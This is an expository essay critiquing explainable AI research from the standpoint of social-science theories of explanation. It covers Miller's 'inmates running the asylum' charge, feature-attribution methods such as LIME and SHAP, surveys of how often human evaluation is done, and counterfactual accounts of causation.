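# Social-science theories of explanation as a critique of explainable AI

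## What explainable AI does and what counts as an explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods for showing people why an AI system produced an output or took an action. Engineers first built such methods for the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. Work slowed, then picked up again in the 2010s as systems trained on data began to inform decisions about loans, hiring, insurance and prison sentences. Philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists have studied for much longer what an explanation is and what makes one good. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from those fields and argued that XAI should build on them. Most of the vocabulary below comes from that review.

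### Classifiers, agents and why their outputs are hard to account for

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of categories. A training algorithm uses many examples that people have labelled and adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its answers mostly match the labels, so nobody writes the classifier's rules.

An autonomous agent chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Miller's example is a search-and-rescue robot that, after a disaster, has to search, take pictures, hand out first-aid packages and go back to refuel. He expects people to ask such a robot about its goals more often than they would ask a classifier about its purpose. The reason for an action may be the robot's goals, its model of its surroundings, its planning algorithm, or whether that algorithm prioritizes saving time over saving money.

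Some trained models are easy to follow. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the XAI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, give the example of logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, so an executive can see what counts for and against an applicant and defend the system to a regulator. A deep neural network can't be read this way. It passes the input through many layers of simple calculations, and some image classifiers had more than 200 layers by 2016. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe the internal state of such models as "millions of interdependent values". An engineer can print out all of these values, but hardly any of them corresponds on its own to something a person has a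 word for.

### Feature scores and heat maps

Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model can serve as its own explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler model to stand in for it. Much of the XAI research of 2016 and 2017 developed ways to build these simpler models.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the most influential methods for explaining a model's predictions, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Their first example is a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. LIME returns a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with what she knows about the disease.

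To find the weights, LIME first breaks the input into pieces a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It makes thousands of variants of the input by switching random pieces off and runs the original model on each one. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, with one weight per piece, giving more influence to variants closer to the original input. It limits the explanation to a small number of pieces, ten in several of the experiments. The method doesn't need access to the inside of the model, so it works on any classifier.

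Such lists can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. In another test, they trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 people trusted this classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Anyone could recognise the faults in these tests, and a fault that takes expertise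 to recognise would be harder to find.

For images, explainable AI usually produces a heat map. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) computed which regions of a photograph of a cat and a dog supported each of two labels. The map for "tiger cat" covers the cat, and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of the network, a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by how sensitive the chosen label's score is to it, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive part. In the networks the paper describes, the resulting map is 14 by 14 cells, which is too coarse to show why the network predicted "tiger cat" rather than another kind of cat. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combined it with a finer method that highlights the stripes and pointed ears.

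Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods share one form. Each approximates the model's output for a single input by a sum:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is a baseline output, and φᵢ is the score of feature i. Methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to the output are called feature attribution methods. Lundberg and Lee also proved that only one set of scores of this form meets three conditions: the scores and the baseline add up to the model's actual output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. These scores are the Shapley values of cooperative game theory. The Shapley value of feature i is the change in the output when feature i is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features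 one at a time. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, estimates these values.

A list of scores does not show all the choices behind it. LIME draws its variants at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that this sampling makes the scores uncertain. The method also has to define what it means for a feature to be absent. A word can be deleted from a text, but a loan model cannot evaluate an applicant without a salary value, so the method has to substitute another salary, and Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that it is unclear which. With images, the usual approach is to paint over a patch, but if the paint is grey, pixels that were already grey will seem to have had no effect.

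### Explainer, explainee and three senses of "explanation"

Miller calls whoever gives an explanation the explainer and whoever receives it the explainee. In XAI, the explainer is typically software and the explainee a person. Philosophers call the thing being explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. In the flu example, the explanandum is the model's prediction, and the explanans is the list of symptoms with their weights.

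"Explanation" itself is ambiguous between an activity and its result, and Miller divides the activity again, which leaves him with three senses.

- The cognitive process consists of working out the causes of an event and choosing some of them as the explanation. An investigator who reconstructs how a forest fire began is doing this.
- The product is what comes out of that work, for instance the sentence "lightning struck a dry tree". Miller treats the product as an answer to a why-question.
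- The social process passes the knowledge on, until the explainee has enough to understand the causes. It happens when the investigator talks to a resident, who may want to know about the missing firebreak instead.

Social scientists call the identification of causes attribution, and they count it as only one part of explaining. In *Contrastive Explanation*, a companion paper on the logic of why-questions, Miller (2018) gives LIME as an example of causal attribution. His review argues more bluntly that extracting a chain of causes and showing it to someone is not explaining, because a lay user often cannot interpret the chain. This is partly a decision about how to use the word. A specialist debugging a classifier may need only the weights, and Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such approximations serve experts well. But the distinction does identify what LIME and Grad-CAM leave out.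 They automate much of the cognitive process and deliver a product, but leave the social process to whoever reads the output.

Writers on AI often confuse explanation with interpretability and justification, which are close to it in meaning. Miller takes interpretability to be the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Explaining the decision is one way to improve that understanding, and building a simpler system is another. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, whether or not they describe how the system reached it. A bank could justify refusing a loan by citing the applicant's low income, even if its model had based the refusal on the postcode.

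### Everyday and scientific explanation

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers who wrote about explanation focused on science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* dates the recent discussion from the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel stated most influentially. On that model, to explain an event is to deduce it from true statements that include at least one law of nature. For example, we explain why a metal bar expanded by deducing the expansion from the fact that someone heated the bar and the law that metals expand when heated.

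Everyday explanation concerns why a particular fact came about, such as a decision, a label or a person's behaviour. Miller limits his review mainly to explanations of this kind because, he argues, users lose trust when they cannot understand a specific decision they have observed, and they rarely want a general theory of the system. The line between particular and general explanations is not sharp. In *The structure and function of explanations*, a 2006 review, the psychologist Lombrozo notes that anyone who explains a forest fire by lightning presupposes that lightning can start fires. The explainer does not need to state this general regularity or deduce anything from it.

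Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that requests for explainable AI are requests for everyday explanations, since they concern a particular decision or trained model. But they argue that the methods' outputs look more like scientific models, which are rough approximations that hold over a limited range. Newtonian physics, for example, works for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Physicists know those limits, but a loan applicant who receives a list of weights doesn't know where the list stops being accurate, and can be misled as soon as they reason beyond their own case.

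According to social scientists, everyday explanation has four properties. It is causal, in that people cite what brought an event about and are unsatisfied by a statistical generalisation with no cause behind it. It is contrastive, in that someone who asks why a thing happened (the fact) wants to know why it happened rather than some alternative (the foil). It is selective, in that people pick one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, explaining a forest fire by the lightning and not by the oxygen in the air. It is social, in that explainers fit what they say to what they think the explainee already believes.

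### Miller's arthropod classifier

Miller illustrates these ideas with a hypothetical program that sorts pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, for entomologists. It has learned from a large set of sound data and is highly accurate. It uses five features to tell four kinds of arthropod apart.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
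| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Miller offers the table as a layperson's model, and it is not entomologically accurate, since most beetles have four wings, the front pair hardened into cases. As a classifier, the table is a function with five inputs and one output. If the five values match a row, the output is that animal's name. Otherwise the output is "Unknown", as it would be for a spider that has lost a leg.

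Miller also imagines a conversation with the program. A user asks why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, and the program replies that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six. Asked how it got eight, the program highlights the legs it counted. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and the program answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in the training data carried the label "Spider". The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program answers that its function is only to classify arthropods. Miller calls the dialogue idealised, and no feature-attribution method could produce it. The user asks about the label, the image processing, the training data and the program's purpose, but a list of scores for the five features helps explain only the label.

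Even there the scores can be uninformative. Suppose the program labels a picture "Bee", the output counts as 1 for "Bee" and 0 for anything else, and a feature is switched off by giving it a value that appears in no row. The output is then 1 only when all five features are on, so the Shapley formula gives each of them exactly one fifth. This is correct as attribution, since changing any one feature would have changed the label. But six legs, five eyes and compound eyes score as high as the stinger and the four wings, even though a fly also has the first three and they therefore don't distinguish it from a bee.

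Mittelstadt and colleagues use the same animals to show a different weakness, in any method that gives each feature a single weight. Someone who thinks a creature is a bee and then hears that it has three wings will assume that it lost one. If they hear that it has two, they may well decide it is a fly. A single weight cannot represent the effect of the wings, because that effect depends on how large the change is. The same person would want both eight legs and no wings before accepting that the creature is a spider. It is unclear whether that belief depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings or weakly on both, and a sum of separate scores has no term for the combination.

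## The charge that researchers built explanations for themselves

In a short workshop paper, *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) of the University of Melbourne warned that XAI researchers risked designing explanations for themselves. The title, partly a joke, refers to *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, in which the software designer Alan Cooper argued that software is often badly designed because programmers, not interaction designers, make the design decisions and end up designing for themselves. Miller and his colleagues included themselves in the criticism: "most of us as AI researchers are building explanatory agents for ourselves". They saw this as a reason why researchers build methods that give unhelpful answers, such as telling a person who asks why a picture shows a bee that five features each count for one fifth.

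Miller and colleagues start from the premise that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help someone who doesn't. An engineer who reads a LIME score knows that it is a coefficient in an approximation, and may not notice that a loan applicant has no way of knowing this. Miller and colleagues demand that researchers build their methods on what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists have found out about explanation, and that they evaluate those methods with data on how people behave. A researcher can do either without the other, so the charge needs evidence on both.

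### The survey of a workshop reading list

For evidence, Miller and colleagues scored papers from the reading list of the workshop they were submitting to, which was held at a large AI conference in 2017. The organisers had asked people to send in related work, but Miller and colleagues had sent nothing, so they had not picked the sample to suit their argument. In May 2017 the list held 23 papers. They left out one, a survey by Lombrozo of psychological research on explanation, because it belonged to the literature they wanted others to read. They scored the other 22 and judged 5 off topic, which left 17.

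They used two scales:

- **Use of social science, 0 to 2.** A paper scored 1 if it cited at least one work on how people explain or attribute causes. The cited work had to rest on experiments with people, and it had to come from outside computer science or add to the understanding of explanation in general. A paper scored 2 if it also described an algorithm for generating explanations that derived from such work.
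- **Human evaluation, 0 or 1.** A paper scored 1 if its evaluation used data from human behavioural studies.

On the use of social science, 11 of the 17 papers scored 0, four scored 1 and one scored 2. Miller and colleagues left one unscored because they could not find a work it cited. On human evaluation, ten papers scored 0 and four scored 1. The other three were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. In their text, Miller and colleagues count four papers that cited relevant social science, including one that built a model on it, but their table has five, four with a score of 1 and one with a score of 2. The paper-by-paper scores in their appendix agree with the table.

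The appendix also shows a pattern that the paper doesn't discuss. In this small sample of 17 papers, the researchers who cited social science were not the ones who tested their methods on people. The four papers with a human evaluation all scored 0 on social science. Of the five that cited social science, three had no human evaluation, and the other two were a position paper and a survey.

### Miller's review

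The workshop paper refers readers to Miller's long review of the literature, a first version of which appeared the same year. Miller repeats the charge there, writing that most XAI work relies on its researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation. To give researchers a better basis, he chose current theories relevant to AI from the publications he surveyed, described the experiments behind many of them and suggested how AI researchers might use each one. He did not survey XAI methods, and he covered the philosophy of causation only where it bears on explanation.

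Social psychologists had studied how people explain each other's behaviour for over 50 years, and cognitive psychologists had studied how people generate and judge explanations for over 20. Much of this work came after the expert systems of the 1980s, so the first builders of explanation software could not have used it. But findings about how people explain things to each other need not apply to machines. Miller, following de Graaf and Malle, argues that they do apply, because people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. The argument is more convincing for a rescue robot than for a program that scores loan applications.

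Miller thinks that the four properties of everyday explanation all reduce to its dependence on context. The explainee cares about only some of the causes, the explainer picks from those, and the two may then argue about the choice. Miller believed that most AI researchers were unaware of these findings. Some did cite theories of explanation, but social scientists no longer held all of them. Miller and colleagues advise against two that appeared in XAI articles, Hempel's deductive model and Harold Kelley's covariation model, in which people attribute an effect to whatever varies along with it.

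Miller's review was widely read. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, suggest that it may have convinced XAI researchers of the importance of counterfactual explanations, which state how the input would have to differ for the output to differ. Researchers still build on it. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), for example, takes its account of what people look for in an explanation from Miller.

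But citing the psychology does not always change the method. Designers of counterfactual methods generally agree that a good explanation changes few features, and Keane and colleagues note that these designers sometimes support this "with a hand-wave" to research on human memory. Most never specify a number, and the numbers given by the rest range from one or two features to as many as thirty.

### A "do it yourself kit"

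Mittelstadt and colleagues also think that XAI has missed what lay people need, but they blame what its methods produce, which they liken to scientific models rather than everyday explanations. They call a simplified model a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. Someone with a simplified model of a loan classifier can enter a higher salary and see what happens, or search for a change that would get the loan approved, without asking anyone. This offers more than a single explanation does, but the person has to work out the explanation themselves.

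Using a simplified model safely also takes knowledge. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, who sorted a model's properties into those known to match the real thing, those known not to match it and those nobody has checked. A person relying on the model has to know which properties belong in each group. The model's builder has to trade off simplicity, the number of cases covered and accuracy on those cases, so any model simple enough for a lay reader will be wrong somewhere. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, XAI researchers generally avoided the work of finding out where their models were wrong.

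This argument is in one way stronger than the one about inmates, because it does not depend on what researchers have read. A researcher could know all of Miller's sources and test a list of weights on hundreds of people who liked it, and the weights could still mislead anyone who applied them to a different case. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite the 2017 survey in support but misreport it, saying that none of the papers on the list used social science, when Miller and colleagues counted four or five.

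### Weaknesses in the evidence, and engineers as users

Miller and colleagues call their survey "merely illustrative", though they add that it fits the other papers they have read. It covers too few papers to describe the field. Even if the 14 papers scored for human evaluation had been a random sample, a result of 4 out of 14 would be compatible with a true share of about 8% to 58%.

The scale for social science has its own problem, because it measures references. A paper could earn a point with one suitable citation, yet LIME scored 0 even though its developers had run several experiments with people. They recruited workers without expertise in machine learning through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Some workers chose the better of two classifiers after reading explanations of both, and others marked words that a classifier should stop using. The developers were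 hardly building explanations just for themselves. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the work remarkable and saying that LIME's developers had built up their own understanding of how people evaluate explanations. They reply, sensibly and much more mildly than in their title, that many researchers will not be able to do this and that published research is a sound place for them to start. They also accept that not every paper needs an experiment with people.

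Cooper's complaint also depends on the designer and the user being different people, and in XAI they are often the same. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) studied how organisations used these methods and found that most deployments served machine learning engineers debugging their own models. An engineer who builds a debugging tool for engineers is building for the intended user. But the finding also fits the charge. Bhatt and colleagues describe limitations that make the techniques harder to use for end users, so engineers may be the main users because the methods don't suit anyone else.

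Engineers also can't safely trust their intuitions about what helps other engineers. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which eleven AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular interpretability tools. They tended to misread the charts and trust them too much, even when the researchers had manipulated the output to make no sense. A follow-up survey of about 200 machine learning professionals found similar confusion. The demand for testing on people therefore applies to expert users too, which goes further than Cooper's analogy would suggest.

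### Later counts

Three later surveys counted human studies in larger sets of papers and got very different results. Keane and colleagues reviewed research on counterfactual explanations. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about each XAI paper from three leading machine learning conferences.

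| Survey | Papers counted | Papers with a human study |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 from a workshop reading list | 4 (29%) |
| Keane and colleagues | 117 on counterfactual explanations | 36 (31%) |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that matched keywords | 128 (0.7%) |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2023–2024 | 11% |

Other writers quote different percentages from Keane and colleagues because the survey contains several. The 31% covers user studies of any kind, including those that only compare having some counterfactual explanation with having none. Only 25 papers tested their own proposed method on users. Keane and colleagues give this as 21%, which matches 25 out of 117, although their abstract presents it as a share of the 100 methods they surveyed. Of the 100 papers that proposed a method, 7 compared it with another method in a user study. *Counterfactual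 Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the original survey, gives the 31% as 36 out of 127 papers, and its abstract uses the 7% for methods tested on users at all. The 25 papers matter most for the charge against researchers, because a study showing that people benefit from counterfactuals in general does not show whether a new algorithm produces good ones.

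The 0.7% figure requires more careful interpretation. Suh and colleagues first found the 18,254 papers by searching titles and abstracts for "XAI", or for words such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". They then searched the same titles and abstracts for signs of a human evaluation, which left 253 papers. After reading these, they discarded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their explanations on people. The percentage is 128 divided by 18,254.

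Suh and colleagues therefore counted the other 18,001 papers as having no human study without reading them. The second search required a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview", but did not include "study". It would miss an abstract that reported "a user study with 200 participants" but contained none of the listed combinations, and any paper that described its experiment only in the main text. The 128 is thus a minimum, and nobody knows how far it is below the true number. Reading a random sample of the other papers, even a few hundred, would have given an estimate.

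The count of 18,254 papers has the opposite fault, because it includes too many. A paper in which chemists use an interpretable model to study a material can match the first search without offering an explanation to any user. Suh and colleagues grant that work aimed at scientific discovery may not need a human evaluation, but suppose that such work is a small minority. They add that if they had missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would still be only 7%. This is a fair defence of their general conclusion that human testing is uncommon, but not of the figure in their title.

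Suh and colleagues' findings on the papers they did read are more reliable. Nearly half of the papers that used the language of human evaluation did not include one. Among the 128 that did, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many did little more than ask participants whether they found the output explainable. Suh and colleagues also repeat an error about the survey that inspired them, writing that none of its 23 papers included empirical testing. In that survey, Miller and colleagues credited five of the papers with such testing, four of them on topic and one off topic.

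Moshkovitz and colleagues come closer to a usable estimate, because the model worked through every paper they included. When they checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. The 12% error rate is about as large as the 11% they report for user studies, so the 11% is rough as well. Their count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Judging from all four counts, probably between a tenth and a third of papers proposing or studying explanation methods test anything on people, depending on the topic and venue, and fewer test the specific method they propose.

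All of this concerns only the second demand. None of the later surveys counted how many papers use social science. Suh and colleagues considered doing so, but found the 2017 criteria unclear and possibly outdated, and left the count for later. The only numerical evidence for the claim that XAI researchers ignore the social sciences still comes from the 17 papers from 2017.

### The charge in 2025 and 2026

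Miller (2021) continued the argument in *Explainable AI*, a set of slides for a talk. He addressed AI researchers as "fellow inmates" and asked them for models based on the evidence and for validation on human behaviour "at some point". He asked social scientists, whom he called the "wardens", to help connect the two fields.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, repeat the charge in its strongest form, writing that XAI research is arguably driven by researchers' interests and not by what applications need. In the published version (2026), they limit this to "much" XAI research. Two of them, David Martens and Foster Provost, had written one of the papers that scored 0 on both scales in 2017. They offer no new count and appeal to their long experience as researchers and practitioners. Their evidence is mostly examples, such as a bank that sends a rejected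 applicant a SHAP list of the 100 most important features when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval.

Others now give a different diagnosis. Jessica Hullman argues in a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, that the field never did a good job of establishing what an explanation is supposed to do. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree. They found that 77% of the papers in their survey proposed a new method, while 11% contained a formal definition of what explanations should achieve. They also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about their own projects. About three quarters said that explanation methods had helped them at least moderately, but 44% had trouble explaining the results to end users, and the same share did not know how to check whether an explanation was good. People who had found the methods useful may have been more likely to answer.

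On this view, reading psychology would help but would not be enough. Miller's sources describe what people generally find satisfying in an explanation, but they don't determine whether a given explanation is meant to help an engineer fix a model or an applicant get a loan. An explanation could succeed at one and fail at the other.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, accept both complaints. They write that most evaluations still use measures that don't involve people, such as the number of features a counterfactual changes, and that these rarely reflect whether an explanation is useful. They want researchers to state a purpose and measure how well it is achieved. Because experiments with people are expensive and hard to reproduce, they also tested language models as substitutes for participants. They adapted five published human studies and checked whether 14 models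 ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had. In the study where participants used explanations to improve a classifier, 12 of the 14 models leaned towards the human ranking, but the agreement was statistically clear for only five. Kenny and colleagues recommend such models as a complement to user testing, not a replacement.

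## Why people explain by causes rather than statistics

A program that explains events by their causes, as Miller recommends, needs a definition of "cause", and philosophers have long disagreed about how to define it. Under the regularity theory, usually credited to David Hume, one type of event causes another if the second always follows the first. But a falling barometer regularly comes before a storm and doesn't cause it.

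Most recent definitions of causation start from a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if things had gone differently. C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Lawyers call this the but-for test. By this test, a falling barometer does not cause a storm, because the storm would have come even if someone had jammed the needle.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example to show where the but-for test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's. Her throw therefore does not count as a cause under the test, even though nearly everyone would say that she broke the bottle.

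Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition that handles such cases, and it is the one Miller recommends to AI researchers. It describes a situation by variables and by structural equations, which give the value of each variable in terms of others. Here there are five variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT), Suzy's rock hits (SH), Billy's rock hits (BH) and the bottle shatters (BS). Three of them have these equations:

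- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, otherwise 0
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, otherwise 0

The values of factors outside the model, called the context, determine whether the children throw. In this context both children throw, and the equations give SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. Suzy's throw is an actual cause of the shattering if it meets three conditions.

- **AC1: the cause and the effect both happened.** Suzy threw and the bottle shattered.
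- **AC2: changing the cause removes the effect, if we may hold some other variables at the values they actually had.** Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle, so we hold BH at 0. If Suzy now doesn't throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives. Billy's throw fails this condition. If he doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still hits, and no choice of variables to hold fixed will change that.
- **AC3: the cause has no superfluous parts.** "Suzy and Billy both threw" meets AC1 and AC2, since the bottle survives if neither throws. But Suzy's throw meets them alone, so Billy's drops out.

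This is Halpern's 2015 version. The 2001 and 2005 versions differ from it only in AC2, which allows other variables to take values they did not actually have and needs an extra condition to rule out Billy's throw as a cause. If lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn down a forest, for example, the older versions count each as a cause, while the 2015 version counts only the two together. Miller's informal summary of AC2 leaves out the other variables, which reduces it to the but-for test that Suzy's throw fails.

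The verdict also depends on the model. Without SH and BH, the only equation makes the bottle shatter if either child throws, and nothing distinguishes Suzy from Billy. Halpern and Pearl accept this, and think people who disagree about a cause should argue about which model describes the situation better. Halpern adds that he knows of no way to prove any definition right, and that one can show at most that it is useful.

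For a simple classifier, there is little dispute about the equations, because the program supplies them. But all five features of the bee in Miller's table pass the but-for test, so all three versions of the definition count them as causes. The definition gives no reason to mention one feature before another, and neither do the equal Shapley scores. A definition of causation alone therefore cannot reproduce the choice people make when they explain.

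### Watching people imagine what would have happened

A definition of cause can be useful to philosophers and computer scientists without describing how people think. Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Eye-tracking causality*, tested whether people imagine what would have happened without the cause. Participants watched 18 short clips, twice each, in which ball A hit ball B and B then went through a gate or missed it. The researchers recruited 40 people in three groups and analysed the ten in each group with the least missing eye-tracking data.

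One group judged whether B would have gone through the gate if A had not been there. A second judged whether A had caused B to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so. The third judged only what happened, such as whether B had gone through the middle of the gate. The second group's question contained no counterfactual wording, but their eyes moved like the first group's. Before the collision, 23% of the second group's eye movements landed near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 22% in the first group and 6% in the third.

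The more certain the first group was that the outcome would have been different without A, the more strongly the second group called A the cause, with a correlation of 0.92 between the predicted and actual ratings. How narrowly B missed or entered the gate did not affect the second group's ratings. These results are hard to explain with process theories, which define causing something as passing on a quantity such as momentum, because A hit B in every clip.

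One group in the experiment never heard the counterfactual question, yet looked along the same path as the group that did. This makes the evidence stronger than Miller's description suggests, because he writes as if the researchers had asked everyone the question. However, the researchers counted these looks before the balls collided, so strictly speaking the participants were predicting a hypothetical future. Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that this was the best way for participants to gather the information they would need for their later judgement. Each clip also had only one candidate cause. Gerstenberg and colleagues accept that a simple comparison with and without the cause cannot account for judgements about cases such as an election won by a thousand votes, where no single vote makes a difference.

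### "Probabilities probably don't matter"

Miller summarises the research on statistics as "probabilities probably don't matter", but adds that truth and likelihood do matter in an explanation. Citing a probability is less effective than citing a cause, and people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless they also learn what causes it.

Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that 80% of people with her profile fail to repay. She can believe the figure and still wonder why they fail. If the bank adds that most of them work on short-term contracts and lose their income when the contracts end, she has a cause and can check whether it applies to her.

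A statistic can answer a why-question when it describes a cause. In Miller's imagined dialogue, a user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. The labels in its training data are a good answer because they caused the program to associate spiders with eight legs, but they would be a bad answer to a child who asked why spiders have eight legs.

Part of Miller's support comes from the experiments that exposed problems with Kelley's covariation model, a statistical account of everyday explanation. The collision study is weaker support, since it didn't compare causal explanations with statistical ones. It even shows that probability affects causal judgments, because people called A the cause more readily when they were surer that A had made a difference. The slogan is best read as advice about what to put in an explanation, since people may use probabilities to find a cause and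 still not want to hear about them.

### What-, how- and why-questions

Miller sorts explanatory questions into three classes, adapting Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses an example of Pearl's that helps to separate these classes. The season affects both whether a farmer uses a lawn sprinkler and whether it rains, and both the sprinkler and the rain make the pavement slippery.

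| Question | Reasoning it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Associative: infer unobserved events from observed ones | The sprinkler ran for ten minutes today. What season is it likely to be? |
| How? | Interventionist: change something and see whether the event still happens | If the farmer turns the sprinkler on for ten minutes, how slippery will the pavement get? |
| Why? | Counterfactual: undo something that happened and work out what would have followed | The pavement was slippery this morning. Would it have been slippery without the sprinkler? |

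Seeing the sprinkler on and turning it on lead to different predictions. Write s for slipperiness, d for the sprinkler's running time and r for rain:

p(s | d) = Σ p(s | d, r) p(r | d)

p(s | do(d)) = Σ p(s | d, r) p(r)

Both sums run over the possible amounts of rain. The first uses the rain that is usual when the sprinkler has run for that long, which may be very little if the farmer mostly uses it in dry months. The second uses the rain over the whole year, because turning the sprinkler on as an experiment does not change the season. Answering the why-question also requires working out how much it rained on this particular morning, then keeping that rain fixed and taking away only the sprinkler.

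### Causes of the output and causes in the world

A model's user may want to know why the model predicted that a particular customer will renew, or why customers renew. SHAP changes the inputs and runs the model again, so its scores describe the model's behavior. But a chart listing "discount, advertising, bug reports" is easy to misread as a list of what makes customers stay.

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP's developer Scott Lundberg, show how badly interpreting a predictive model causally can go in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. They simulated 10,000 subscribers so that they knew the true effect of each variable. They then trained a model to predict who would renew and applied SHAP to it.

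| Feature | Effect on the model's prediction | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Raises it | None |
| Discount | Lowers it | Raises it slightly |
| Advertising spend | Raises it | None |
| State of the economy | Raises it | Raises it |

Customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs, report them, and renew. The data had no column for need, so the model used bug reports as a sign of it. Discounts went mostly to customers who needed the product less. Advertising tracked usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal, so the model used advertising as a single feature that summarised both.

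These scores describe the model accurately. Anyone who enters a higher number of bug reports will see the prediction rise. The scores are wrong only as advice, because a manager who followed them would ask the engineers for more bugs. Dillon and colleagues point out that the advertising score is more dangerous because nobody would find it odd.

Researchers have also disagreed about how far a feature score should reflect the world. Suppose a loan model uses income and ignores postcode, but people in some postcodes earn more. To score the postcode, SHAP has to fill in an income. If it uses incomes typical of that postcode, they change the output, so the postcode gets a nonzero score even though the model ignores it. If it draws incomes from all applicants, the postcode scores zero. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends the second approach, arguing that a score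 should measure what happens when someone intervenes on the model's inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the use. A lender explaining a credit decision should be true to the model, while a biologist looking for genes linked to a disease should be true to the data.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) raises a different objection to scores that describe only the model. They leave out a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that acts through other features, although people tend to cite such causes. The paper proposes scores that build in the causal relations between features, but someone has to know those relations first. Scores that are true to the data would not have helped the manager, because the data contained the same misleading correlation. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature scores from only the data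 and the predictions, without access to the model, so its scores can only be true to the data.

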